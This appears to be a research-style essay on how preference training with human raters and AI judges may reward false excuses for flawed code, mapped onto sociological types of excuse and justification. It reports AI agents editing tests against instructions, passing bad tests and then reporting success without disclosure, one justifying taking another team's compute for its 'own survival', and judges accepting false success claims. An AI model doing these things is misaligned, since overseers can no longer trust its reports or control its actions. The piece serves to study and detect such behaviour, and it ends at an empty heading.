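# How human raters and AI judges reward blame-deflecting explanations in preference-based training

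## How raters' choices train a language model

In preference-based training, developers show human raters, or another AI system, two or more answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the language model to produce more answers of that kind. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it strongly affects the tone, length and helpfulness of the model's answers. An answer to a practical request often contains both the work and remarks about the work, and the preference covers both. When the work has a flaw, the remarks may explain it away. If raters then rate the flawed answer higher than they would have without the remarks, training will tend to produce more such remarks.

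A coding assistant gives a simple case. A user asks it to repair a function in a program. The assistant rewrites the function and runs the project's tests, and one test still fails. It can hand over the same code in any of four ways:

- silently, with no mention of the test
- with a false excuse: a note that the test is unreliable, when the test is in fact fine
- with a justification: a note that the failing case does not matter
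- with an honest error report: a note that the repair is incomplete and does not yet cover that case

(An excuse places the cause of a fault outside the speaker's control, while a justification accepts responsibility for the result and denies that it is bad. Sociologists call both *accounts*.)

Which version a hurried rater scores highest depends largely on whether the rater knows that a test failed. If the screen does not show the test run, the silent version looks finished and probably scores highest, while the honest report reveals a defect that the rater would have missed. If the failure is visible, silence looks careless, and the rater has to choose between a note admitting that the job is unfinished and notes giving a reason to treat it as finished. A rater with time to read the test and rerun it would presumably put the honest report first, since only that version shows the user what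 still needs doing, but a rater with only a minute might well prefer another.

The excuse that a test is broken can be plausible, because tests are sometimes wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on how it rewards its coding models, gives examples of tests that check something unrelated to the task or accept only output that contains a typing error. A false claim that a test is broken can be worded identically to a true one, so the only way to tell them apart is to check the test.

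### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually start with a model that can already follow instructions. They generate two answers to the same prompt, preferably from the model being trained or a close relative, and show them to a rater. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says raters commonly use either a five-point scale, which runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. The two answers with that label form a preference pair.

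The label is relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct. If a rater compares any two of the four versions above, a broken repair will enter the data as the chosen answer. That need not do harm, because a model can still learn something useful from the better of two bad answers. But when the code is equally bad in both, the commentary determines which answer the rater chooses.

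People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly raters would rate an answer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns that prediction as a single number. Developers fit it to the preference pairs until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

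If raters choose the false excuse over the honest report slightly more often than the reverse, across many programs, a reward model fitted to their choices will tend to score answers that blame a test slightly higher. The policy produces many thousands of answers during training, and each one that blames a test receives this small bonus, even though nobody wanted excuses or asked for them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, make the general point that a reward model reproduces the weaknesses of the people whose ratings it imitates. Whether those weaknesses include a preference for excuses is an empirical question.

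### Direct training, AI judges and written criteria

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, classes DPO as a one-stage method, whereas fitting a reward model and then optimising against it takes two stages. The result for the failing test is much the same, because if the chosen answer contains the excuse, DPO makes the excuse more likely along with the rest of the answer.

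A larger change is the use of AI judges, which are language models that compare, score or pass answers in place of a person. Cost is a strong reason to use them. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and adds that many new teams rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. People are still involved, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers as part of the training data. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. An effect found only in people, or only in AI judges, could therefore matter much more for some models than for others.

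AI judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the policy writes eight candidate answers to an instruction. A judge scores each answer twice against the rubric, and the researchers average the two scores. The best complete candidate and the worst one become a preference pair for DPO if their scores differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from zero to one. Alternatively, the judge's score serves directly as the reward while the policy trains. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise treats DPO as one of several ways to use rubric scores. The wording of the rubric therefore matters a good deal. If the criterion is "All tests pass" and the judge checks, an excuse does not help. Under "Explains the changes clearly and addresses open problems", a false excuse and an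 honest report might both earn points.

For code, tests can also supply the reward. In the standard arrangement, as the Qwen Team describes it, a program applies the model's changes to the project, runs the test suite, and returns pass or fail. The result depends only on the final state of the files, not on the note to the user, so all four versions of the failed repair would get the same zero. Excuses can raise the reward only where a person or an AI judge reads the answer, which remains common even in coding. The same team uses test suites for repairs to existing software, rubric-based judges for web pages, user feedback for everyday agent work, and an AI evaluator for whole projects written from scratch.

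### What raters see, and for how long

In the simplest setup, a rater sees the request, two finished answers side by side, and a scale. A log may record the commands the assistant ran, their output and the files it opened, but the rater rarely has it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for evaluators in general, human or not: they typically see the final answer and the surface of the written reasoning, and have no access to the computation behind them.

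Raters who see only the text of an answer are at a serious disadvantage when judging code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people misjudged whether a program was correct when they could not run it. The BigCodeArena platform is built on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site that shows two answers as static text, but it also runs the code and lets users click through the result, edit the program and try again. Most AI judges also agreed better with people's choices when given the results of running the code. Outside programming, annotators in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) saw reference notes next to the answers and scored each answer separately for factual grounding before comparing the two. Raters with this kind of help have a fair chance of catching a false excuse.

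Time is the other constraint, and the time raters take varies widely with the task. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) made 2,100 judgements of helpfulness, taking an average of 57 seconds each (median 47), excluding idle pauses. Explaining their reasons afterwards took another four and a half to five minutes per item, which suggests that a one-minute choice leaves much unexamined. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes to make a simple choice between two long answers to deliberately hard questions.

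More time and better tools do not guarantee that raters will catch faulty code. Wen and colleagues gave experienced programmers ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and let them write tests and run the code. In a pilot study, participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A repair that fails only on an unusual input would probably pass such tests, and a note that the input does not matter would give the rater another reason to stop checking.

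Quick judgements are also inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small check in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs in which people had marked one answer as "much better". Random noise like this mostly cancels out over a large dataset, but a preference that many raters share for one kind of remark would not, and it could be far too small to notice in any single comparison.

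Rating tasks usually do not ask raters to judge the code alone. Raters state an overall preference, and the label applies to the entire answer. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook that a reward model's single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the rater's own psychology and the effect of the interface. In ordinary data, the two answers differ in both their code and their notes, and the label does not show which difference decided the rater's choice. Researchers have tried finer methods, such as marking individual passages as good or bad, but in practice almost everyone trains on whole-answer comparisons. There is also a good reason to score the note, since a user who has to maintain the program needs to know about the failing test. A true explanation is therefore part of good work, and a rater who ignored all commentary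 would rate an honest report no higher than no report.

Written instructions could tell raters how to handle this, for instance by checking any claim about a test before giving credit for it. Outsiders mostly cannot find out whether the instructions do so because, as Lambert notes, companies normally keep them private. Lambert names the instructions OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as one of the first public examples.

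### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, typically by agreeing with their stated beliefs or flattering them. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at the task the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, since agreement can raise ratings whether or not the answer is right.

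A false excuse that earns a better rating fits the definition of reward hacking well, because the score goes up while the function stays broken. It fits sycophancy only in part. If the user has already complained that the tests are flaky, blaming the test also agrees with the user. Without such a cue, the excuse neither flatters nor agrees with the user, so evidence that raters reward agreement does not show that they reward excuses. An honest error report that earns a high rating is neither reward hacking nor sycophancy, even if it uses the same apologetic tone.

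### Three claims to test

A model can learn a habit of making excuses this way only if human raters or AI judges favour them and training passes that preference on to the model. The claims about raters, AI judges and training are separate, and any one could be false even if the others are true.

A clean test of whether human raters favour excused flaws would hold the broken function fixed, change only the accompanying note, and compare the ratings. It would also include an honest report of the flaw, because raters might reward any explanation, true or false. Existing findings about raters are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or long, and an excuse can make an answer both. But Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, found that people comparing answers in chat-based programming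 preferred shorter explanations, so an added paragraph of excuses may lower an answer's rating overall.

*AI judges favour them too.* This needs separate evidence because AI judges are poor stand-ins for people here. Of the 13 that Mittal and colleagues tested on programming tasks, even the best matched developers' choices only 6 to 18% above chance, and in chat the judges preferred longer explanations where people preferred shorter ones. There are signs that a judge can rely on an agent's account of events when better evidence is available. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on records of AI agents operating computers, includes a false success in which the agent's narration outweighed the terminal record, where the required command never appeared. Judges in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error even when the retry was futile. An AI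 evaluator built by the Qwen Team sometimes dismissed failing tests on the ground that the program's different behaviour was acceptable. This is the same justification as in the example, but here the judge supplied it unprompted. None of these observations comes from adding an excuse to a fixed piece of failed work and measuring the change in score.

Training can turn raters' preference for blame-deflecting explanations into model behaviour. The reward model might not capture a small preference, or stronger pressures might outweigh it, such as a test suite that rewards only working code. The policy must also produce excuses now and then before training can reinforce them. It need not reason about its graders, because the algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring text, including well-rated excuses. Some models do reason about them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses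 the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

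## Kinds of excuse and justification, and how they look in model output

To measure whether raters reward excuses, researchers first have to decide which remarks count as excuses. Sociologists already have a classification from Scott and Lyman's *Accounts* (1968), which defines an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". It distinguishes accounts from ordinary explanations, where nobody has done anything improper. A paragraph on why a sorting function returns the wrong order is an account, while one on how the function works is an explanation. An account doesn't have to follow a complaint. Cody and Dunn, in a later work also titled *Accounts*, point out that people sometimes volunteer one when they realise that their behaviour calls for it. A coding assistant does the same when it mentions a failing test before the user asks about it.

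### Four excuses and six justifications

Scott and Lyman illustrate the difference between an excuse and a justification with a soldier who has killed in combat. If he says that killing is wrong but he had to obey orders, he is making an excuse. If he says that the dead were enemies and deserved it, he is justifying what he did.

Scott and Lyman describe four kinds of excuse as examples. In an appeal to accident, the speaker blames a hazard that everyone recognises, such as a traffic jam. This is believable because accidents are rare for any one person, so a man who blames the traffic every morning soon stops being believed. In an appeal to defeasibility, a term from law, the speaker claims that he lacked knowledge or free will. He may say that nobody told him, that someone misled him, that he was drunk or under duress, or that he did not foresee the result. In an appeal to biological drives,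 he blames his body, usually his sexual appetite. In scapegoating, he presents his conduct as a response to what somebody else did.

Scott and Lyman list six justifications. In denial of injury, the speaker claims that the act hurt nobody who matters or had trivial consequences. In denial of the victim, the speaker claims that the injured party deserved it, and Scott and Lyman extend this to objects, such as things that people regard as junk. In condemnation of the condemners, the speaker points out that others have done the same or worse and got away with it. In an appeal to loyalties, the speaker claims that the act served someone to whom they owe allegiance or affection. In a sad tale, the speaker arranges selected and often distorted facts into a bleak past that explains their present state. Scott and Lyman's example is a psychiatric patient who had been studying for a master's degree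 at night while holding down a job, until the load became too heavy. They found the sixth, self-fulfilment, in their San Francisco interviews, where LSD users said that the drug expanded their minds and saw nothing wrong in taking it.

Some types of account can be either an excuse or a justification. Scott and Lyman note that an appeal to loyalties becomes an excuse when the speaker admits that the act was wrong but says that someone else's hold over him drove him to it. Similarly, "You asked me to keep the change small" is an excuse if the assistant concedes that the repair is inadequate, and a justification if it maintains that a small repair was the right one.

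### What came from criminology

Scott and Lyman took four of their justifications from Sykes and Matza's *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), a paper on juvenile delinquency: denial of injury, denial of the victim, condemnation of the condemners and the appeal to higher loyalties. Sykes and Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept the rules they break, and avoid guilt and blame by making exceptions to them. Scott and Lyman included the remaining technique, denial of responsibility, under defeasibility, one of their excuses. Sykes and Matza had defined it broadly, to cover accidents but also unloving parents, bad companions and slum neighbourhoods.

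The meaning of "condemning the condemners" has changed. In Sykes and Matza's version, the offender attacks the critics, for example by claiming that the police are corrupt or that teachers have favourites. Scott and Lyman's later version requires only a comparison with other offenders. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave AI agents a scripted teammate that admitted cheating on a coding task and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." This fits Scott and Lyman's definition but not the older one, because the teammate doesn't attack anyone who objects to the cheating.

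Sykes and Matza also argued that people use these techniques before the act, to make it possible, as well as afterwards. This is hard to observe in people, but many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a researcher can compare it with the final report. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, quote an agent that edited a test file against instructions. The agent wrote in its reasoning that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary", then submitted no report. A rater who sees only final answers would not have read that justification, so it could not have improved the agent's rating.

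### Concessions, refusals and disclaimers

Scott and Lyman's list leaves out people who simply admit fault and people who deny everything. Szwajkowski (1992), in *Accounting for organizational misconduct*, included both by asking whether the speaker admits that the act did net harm and whether the speaker admits responsibility for it.

| | Admits responsibility | Denies responsibility |
|---|---|---|
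| Admits harm | Concession | Excuse |
| Denies harm | Justification | Refusal |

Three of the four replies in the failing-test example are easy to classify. Admitting that the repair is incomplete is a concession, and claiming that the failing case does not matter is a justification by denial of injury. Silence is not an account, but it would become a refusal if the user asked about the test and the assistant insisted that nothing was wrong.

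The note that the test is unreliable is harder to classify. If the failed test run is what needs explaining, the note is an excuse, because it admits the failure and blames the test. If the broken function is what needs explaining, the note is a refusal, because it denies that the function is broken. Treating it as an excuse is reasonable, since the note addresses the failed run. But researchers have to decide what needs explaining before they read the notes, or they will classify similar notes differently.

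Excuses and justifications answer for something that has already gone wrong. In 1975 the sociologists Hewitt and Stokes described remarks that people make before anyone has found fault, and called them disclaimers. Weatherall (2023), in *Disclaimer*, an encyclopedia entry, gives their examples "I'm not prejudiced but" and "I know this sounds stupid". Smith and Asher (1980), in *Organizational Accounts*, list several kinds:

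- hedging, which grants that a plan may fail but asks to try it
- credentialing, which gives credit before criticising
- cognitive disclaimers, which deny exact knowledge but make a proposal anyway
- suspension of judgment, which asks the audience to hear the speaker out
- sin licensing, as when a gas company announces that it will have to bend some "minor" safety rules

"I have not run this code, but it should work" is a hedge that provides an excuse in advance if the code fails. It may also be true and useful, because the user learns to run the code before relying on it. A standard warning under every answer, tested or not, doesn't give the user this information.

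Speakers can also avoid giving an account. Scott and Lyman describe mystification ("It's a long story"), referral to someone better placed to answer, and identity switching, in which the speaker claims to be acting in a different role. An assistant uses referral when it answers a question about its own failed repair with "Please consult the project's maintainers."

### Equivalents in model output

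Scott and Lyman wrote about people, but Smith and Asher applied the same types to organisations, which have no bodies or childhoods. In their examples, an electricity company blames a price rise on unusually cold weather, and an army blames a defeat on poor information about the enemy. Applying the types to a model likewise doesn't require a view on whether it has intentions or feelings. The examples in the table are invented.

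| Type | Example in model output | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | "The tool timed out." | Close |
| Defeasibility | "Your instructions were ambiguous." | Close, as a claim to have lacked information |
| Biological drives | None | No counterpart |
| Scapegoating | "The previous developer's code caused this." | Close |
| Denial of injury | "That case will never come up in practice." | Close |
| Denial of the victim | "The module I deleted was a mess anyway." | Objects only |
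| Condemnation of the condemners | "Most projects skip this check." | Close to Scott and Lyman's version |
| Appeal to loyalties | "I simplified this for readability." | Close, if the reader was meant to benefit |
| Sad tale | "My training data is biased." | Loose |
| Self-fulfilment | None | No counterpart |
| Concession | "My change does not handle empty input." | Close |
| Refusal | "Nothing failed, and the function is correct." | Close |
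| Disclaimer | "I have not run this, but it should work." | Close |

Biological drives and self-fulfilment have no machine counterpart. A model has no body to blame, and "it helped me grow" makes little sense as a defence of a broken function. A model can still produce the words because it learned from human writing. When Ozer and Nti told models to assume human impulses, one justified taking another team's computing time by weighing a day's delay against "my own survival". Without such an instruction, the nearest thing to a biological excuse is probably "Language models sometimes make things up". Scott and Lyman class biological drives among fatalistic excuses, which blame forces beyond the speaker's control, and this remark is fatalistic too.

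Some of the other entries depend on context. "Your instructions were ambiguous" is scapegoating if the assistant had what it needed. "I simplified this for readability" is an account only if the simplification broke something or left out something the user needed.

"My training data is biased" is the hardest to place. Sykes and Matza would probably call it a denial of responsibility, like blaming a slum neighbourhood. It also resembles a sad tale, because it explains a present fault by a bad past. But it could equally be an admission, since a person exists apart from the neighbourhood, while it is much less clear what a model would be apart from its training. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites robot research in which "There was a failure in my speech module" counted as accepting responsibility. Many participants in the chatbot study, however, distinguished the code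 from the programmers and other people behind it. Researchers would do better to record training as a separate kind of cause than to classify it as "self" or "others".

Later criminologists added other types, two of which Ozer and Nti included in their codebook for model output. In the defence of necessity, the speaker claims there was no other way. Postponement means putting the problem off. For example, one model, told to assume human impulses, justified skipping a failing test by saying "I'll fix it later."

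### True and false accounts

None of these schemes sorts accounts by whether they are true. Sykes and Matza deliberately set that question aside because they were interested in how the techniques deflect blame. For Scott and Lyman, an account succeeds when the listener accepts it. They describe a person who answers awkward questions with "family problems" without believing it, because everyone understands the answer and stops asking.

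That approach is sensible for studying how people get along, but it is not enough for studying what training rewards, because a developer who penalised every excuse would also penalise models for correctly reporting a broken tool.

*BayesBench* (2026) uses Scott and Lyman's work in its codebook for posts about personal conflicts to separate the poster's account from actions and outcomes. This lets researchers tell how much a judge responds to facts and how much to framing, but labeling something an "account" doesn't establish whether the poster is telling the truth.

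A false account is not necessarily self-serving. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI agents worked in a chain and could name the link where a defect had entered. When the defect was a missing document, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95% of episodes, and its answers carried almost no information about the true origin. The researchers considered and rejected the explanation that the agents were clearing themselves. The agents could have left the origin blank, but almost never did. A coder who finds a false account should therefore record that it is false, without inferring a motive.

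A model that readily takes the blame may still be wrong about what it did. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models matched three short texts to their writers' ages and genders, then explained their reasoning after the researchers revealed the answers. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of 114 used a form of the word "stereotype". Yet when the texts came without any context, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

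### A rule for coding transcripts

A researcher with a transcript could code each account by answering five questions in order:

1. Is there a flaw? Compare the output with the request, and describe any shortfall in one neutral sentence before reading the model's note. If there is none, the note is an ordinary explanation or a disclaimer, and coding stops.
2. Who or what does the note name as the cause? The options are the model's own conduct, its training, a tool, the user, other people's work, chance, or nothing.
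3. Does the note deny that the result is bad? Together with the cause, the answer usually shows whether the note is a concession, an excuse, a justification or a refusal. If there is no note, record "no account".
4. Can the claim be checked? Name the evidence, such as a log, a file or a fresh run of the test. A transcript usually cannot settle claims about training data or inner reasons.
5. Is the claim true? Record separately whether the named event happened, whether it caused the flaw, and whether the note leaves out something relevant that the model did.

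The last question has several parts because a note can mislead without containing a false statement. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, one of five tests contradicted the instructions, so a complaint about that test would have been true. Some agents instead altered their code to satisfy the bad test, then accurately reported that all tests passed without saying how.

One note may contain several accounts, and each needs its own codes. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) analyses a conversation between a game warden and a hunter who had not tagged a deer. The warden told the hunter that he had to "remember" to tag his deer first, which offered forgetfulness as an excuse. The hunter accepted this excuse and added that he had wanted to get the meat out of the heat before it went to waste. Poulson and colleagues classify the forgetting as defeasibility and the concern about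 waste as a justification. They call an account that one person supplies for another "projected".

Who first suggested an excuse or justification is worth recording. A user who asks "Is that test flaky again?" has offered the assistant an excuse, and if the assistant agrees, sycophancy may better explain its answer. In the Qwen Team's work, the AI evaluator that dismissed failing tests on its own initiative likewise supplied a justification for the response it was judging.

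Two AI judges applied Ozer and Nti's codebook to models' answers about taking shortcuts, and the results suggest that coders can identify the types fairly consistently. The judges' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.64 for condemnation of the condemners to 0.94 for the defence of necessity. A doctoral student settled the disagreements. Most of the disputed codes the student accepted were for condemnation of the condemners, which one judge rarely recorded.

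Keyword searches are less reliable. Ozer and Nti's keyword search found 95 reports in which a cheating agent disclosed the conflict between the test and the instructions. The AI judges counted 259 that disclosed it at least in part, many in neutral phrases such as "compatibility value". *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* used a pattern search and found only 4 of 603 sessions in which a model blamed its errors on the text or the setup. But the 603 include sessions with no error to explain. In the condition without context, the models matched all three texts correctly in 83 of 219 sessions. Coders who first checked for an error would have excluded the correct sessions, and the rate among the rest would be somewhat higher, though still low.

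### When a tool really did fail

Suppose a user asks an assistant to update a program for the current version of a software library. The documentation site times out while the assistant is working, and the updated program crashes because two function names are out of date. The assistant's note reads: "The documentation site timed out, so I used the names I already knew, and some may be out of date."

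The first four answers are simple. There is a flaw, the note names a tool as the cause, it does not deny that the result is bad, and the log of tool calls can confirm or refute it. The note is an excuse, by appeal to accident. Whether it is a true one depends on the rest of the log, which might show any of three things:

- Every request failed, including several retries, and the assistant had no other copy of the documentation. The timeout happened, it caused the flaw, and the note leaves out nothing important. This is a true excuse and also an honest error report.
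- The assistant tried once and gave up, although the project folder contained a copy of the documentation. The timeout happened and contributed to the flaw, but the note leaves out that the assistant could easily have found the right names. Each statement in it is true, yet it is not an honest error report.
- A second request succeeded and returned the current names, and the assistant used the old ones anyway. The timeout happened but did not cause the flaw, so the excuse is false.

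A coder who asked only whether the tool had failed would mark the note as true in all three cases. Without the log, the coder would have to mark the note's truth as unknown.

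## When people accept excuses from one another

When a colleague blames traffic for arriving late to a meeting, the others have no record to check. They judge the excuse by how it sounds and what they know of the speaker. Psychologists have studied such judgments for decades, mostly in offices, classrooms and shops. Their findings are about people judging other people, so they can suggest but not prove how a rater would respond to a model's excuse.

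The broadest evidence is *To justify or excuse?* (2003), Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's meta-analysis of 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected how fairly people thought they had been treated and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Excuses helped more than justifications. Explanations also helped more after unfavourable outcomes and in settings with instrumental, relational or moral implications (roughly, where people had something to lose, a relationship to protect or a principle at stake).

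Shaw and colleagues distinguish providing an explanation from providing an adequate one. Provision is whether someone gives a reason at all, as when a manager explains why they refused a pay rise. Adequacy is how good the reason seems to the person hearing it, so even a false excuse can be adequate. In the failing-test example, adding "this test is unreliable" to an answer that had no explanation is provision. Expanding the note to "this test compares local time with UTC, so it fails after midnight" probably makes it more adequate, whether or not the test really has that fault.

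The meta-analysis based its predictions on Folger and Cropanzano's fairness theory, which holds that people who get a bad outcome ask whether things would have been better otherwise, whether the person responsible could have acted differently, and whether that person should have. An excuse denies that the person could have acted differently, while a justification denies that they should have. Excuses may work better because accepting one only requires the injured party to believe a claim about what happened, whereas accepting a justification requires them to agree that the result was right or worth the harm.

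The quality of an explanation also matters in customer service. In *Explanations*, Bradley and Sparks (2012) asked participants to imagine that a service had failed them, and varied the explanation, the size of the failure and the compensation. Apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications or "referential" accounts, which point to other people who fared worse, but only when participants thought the explanation was good. A poor excuse can backfire, because people may decide that someone who gives an uncorroborated one is deceitful.

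### Causes that people forgive

Bernard Weiner's attribution theory offers an account of what makes an excuse good. People look for causes mainly when something bad or unexpected happens, and Weiner describes the causes they settle on by three properties. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person. Stability is whether it will last. Controllability is whether the person could have done anything about it. The same properties can describe a coding assistant's remarks about a failed repair, as in these invented examples:

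| Remark | Locus | Stability | Controllable by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The package server was down." | External | Temporary | No |
| "I did not run the tests." | Internal | Temporary | Yes |
| "I am unreliable at date arithmetic." | Internal | Lasting | No |
| "This project's tests have always been flaky." | External | Lasting | No |

Whether the cause of a failure was controllable matters most for blame. Observers tend to get angry if it was and to sympathise if it wasn't. Whether the cause is stable affects what they expect next. An assistant that says "I am unreliable at date arithmetic" might therefore win some sympathy and still persuade the user to give the next such task to someone else.

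Juvonen and Weiner (1993), in *An Attributional Analysis of Students' Interactions*, describe a 1980 experiment on controllability. College students read about a classmate who had missed a lecture and wanted to borrow their notes. They were more willing to lend their notes if the classmate had eye trouble than if he or she had gone to the beach. The researchers gave the classmate an eye patch to make the eye trouble believable.

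In a 1987 experiment by Weiner and colleagues, students who came for a study of "first impressions" had to wait 15 minutes for a second participant, who was secretly working for the researchers. The latecomer blamed an exam that had run over, admitted to chatting with friends in the hall, or gave no reason. Latecomers who blamed the exam got better ratings, including for traits such as dependability, than those who admitted to chatting or gave no reason.

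The latecomer blamed an exam that had not taken place. The waiting students could not know this, so they rated the latecomer better for the false excuse than for an admission of fault. A developer would worry about a similar pattern in training, where raters reward a model for a false excuse they cannot check. However, an honest error report gives the rater useful information, which the latecomer's admission did not give the students, and a rater might give the report credit for that.

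The 1987 work also classed the reasons people give as good or bad by whether they provoke negative emotions such as anger. According to the summary in *A closer look at explanations in refusals* (Fang and Zhao, 2026), good reasons tend to be uncontrollable, whether the cause is external ("My car broke down") or internal, such as a broken leg. Bad reasons are usually internal and controllable ("I didn't want to go").

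Juvonen and Weiner describe a 1985 study in which children aged 5 to 12 imagined that they had promised to visit a friend and never turned up. The children heard eight possible reasons, four within their control and four outside it, and said how likely they would be to reveal each one and how angry the friend would be. Even those aged five to seven expected the controllable reasons to cause more anger, and all age groups were more likely to withhold them.

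However, adults sometimes give bad reasons. Fang and Zhao cite a 2020 study by Ning and colleagues on how Chinese participants explained requests, refusals, apologies and other social acts. External, uncontrollable reasons were the most common, at 43%, and got more positive evaluations. Internal, controllable reasons got the worst evaluations, yet made up 30% of the total.

The best explanation also depends on who hears it. Juvonen and Weiner describe experiments in which adolescents chose how to explain a failed exam. They wanted teachers and parents to think they lacked ability, and popular classmates to think they hadn't studied. Students can't control a lack of ability, so it invites sympathy from adults, while not studying may look to classmates like healthy indifference to school. In Fang and Zhao's own data, 100 Chinese university students wrote refusals for a range of situations.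 They mostly gave reasons outside their control, but the mix of reasons changed with the other person's power and how well the two knew each other.

### Excuses, apologies and silence at work

The 1987 experiment compared two kinds of reason with silence but did not include an apology. Mroz and Allen (2019) included one in *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*. They recruited 558 employed people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each one of 12 versions of a 90-second video. In every version, a woman arrives ten minutes late for a meeting and either gives an excuse, apologises or doesn't mention being late. The versions also differed in whether she was habitually late and whether her colleagues complained.

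Participants predicted her performance at work on a five-point scale, averaging 2.84 when she gave an excuse, 2.73 when she apologized and 2.61 when she did neither. Their willingness to help her, also out of five, averaged 3.75, 3.49 and 3.40. Compared with doing neither, giving an excuse raised both measures by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect that would matter over many thousands of ratings. Apologizing was not clearly better than doing neither, although its effect on expected performance became significant when the researchers included the 42 people who had failed attention checks.

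Her history of lateness affected expectations more than anything she said. Expected performance averaged 2.48 when she was always late and 2.99 when she was rarely late, a gap about twice as large as the one between giving an excuse and saying nothing. Mroz and Allen found no sign that the excuse helped her less when she was always late. Participants heard the excuse only once, so this finding need not contradict Scott and Lyman's remark that a man who blames the traffic every morning stops being believed.

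A second study asked people about the last real meeting they had attended, and in 223 cases someone had arrived late. Respondents expected better work from latecomers who had given an excuse than from those who had not (an average of 3.68 against 3.28). A difference remained after the researchers controlled for how well respondents knew the latecomer and how relevant the meeting was. Excuses and apologies are hard to separate in real meetings, because 71% of the excuses came with an apology. An apology increased willingness to help most when it accompanied an excuse. A survey also cannot rule out that more conscientious people are more likely to explain themselves.

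### Owning a mistake or blaming something else

An experiment on trust found that the best response depends on the kind of fault, although the results above seem to favour excuses in general. In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) asked 189 college students to watch a video and decide, as a manager, whether to hire an accountant. The accountant had misfiled a tax return in a previous job, through a failure of competence in some videos and a failure of integrity in others. The accountant always apologised, and either accepted the blame or blamed something external.

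Accepting the blame repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while blaming something external worked better after a failure of integrity. A plausible explanation is that people draw different conclusions from the two kinds of failure. Even a good accountant makes occasional mistakes, so admitting to one does little damage and suggests that it won't happen again. But one dishonest act looks like proof of a dishonest character, and admitting to it removes any remaining doubt. Kim and colleagues point out that people are also least likely to believe an external excuse when the speaker needs it most. They suggest that a breach of integrity does so much harm that even a doubtful excuse may be worth trying.

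Most errors in a model's output resemble failures of competence. A function that sorts a list in the wrong order is much more like a misread tax rule than like fraud. If the experiment's result also applies to models, raters should respond better to "I missed that case" than to "the test is unreliable", at least when they can see the failure. But some conduct, such as altering a test so that broken code passes, looks more like a breach of integrity. For that kind of fault, the external excuse worked better in the experiment. Unfortunately, that is also where users most need a plain admission.

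It is unclear how far this conflicts with the research on lateness. Kim and colleagues compared two apologies, so they did not test an excuse on its own or silence. The experiments also varied different things. The latecomer in 1987 admitted to something they could easily have avoided, while a person who accepts blame for a mistake of competence may not have known better. On Weiner's theory, people should react differently to those two admissions, although both put the cause inside the speaker.

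### Empty reasons and careful readers

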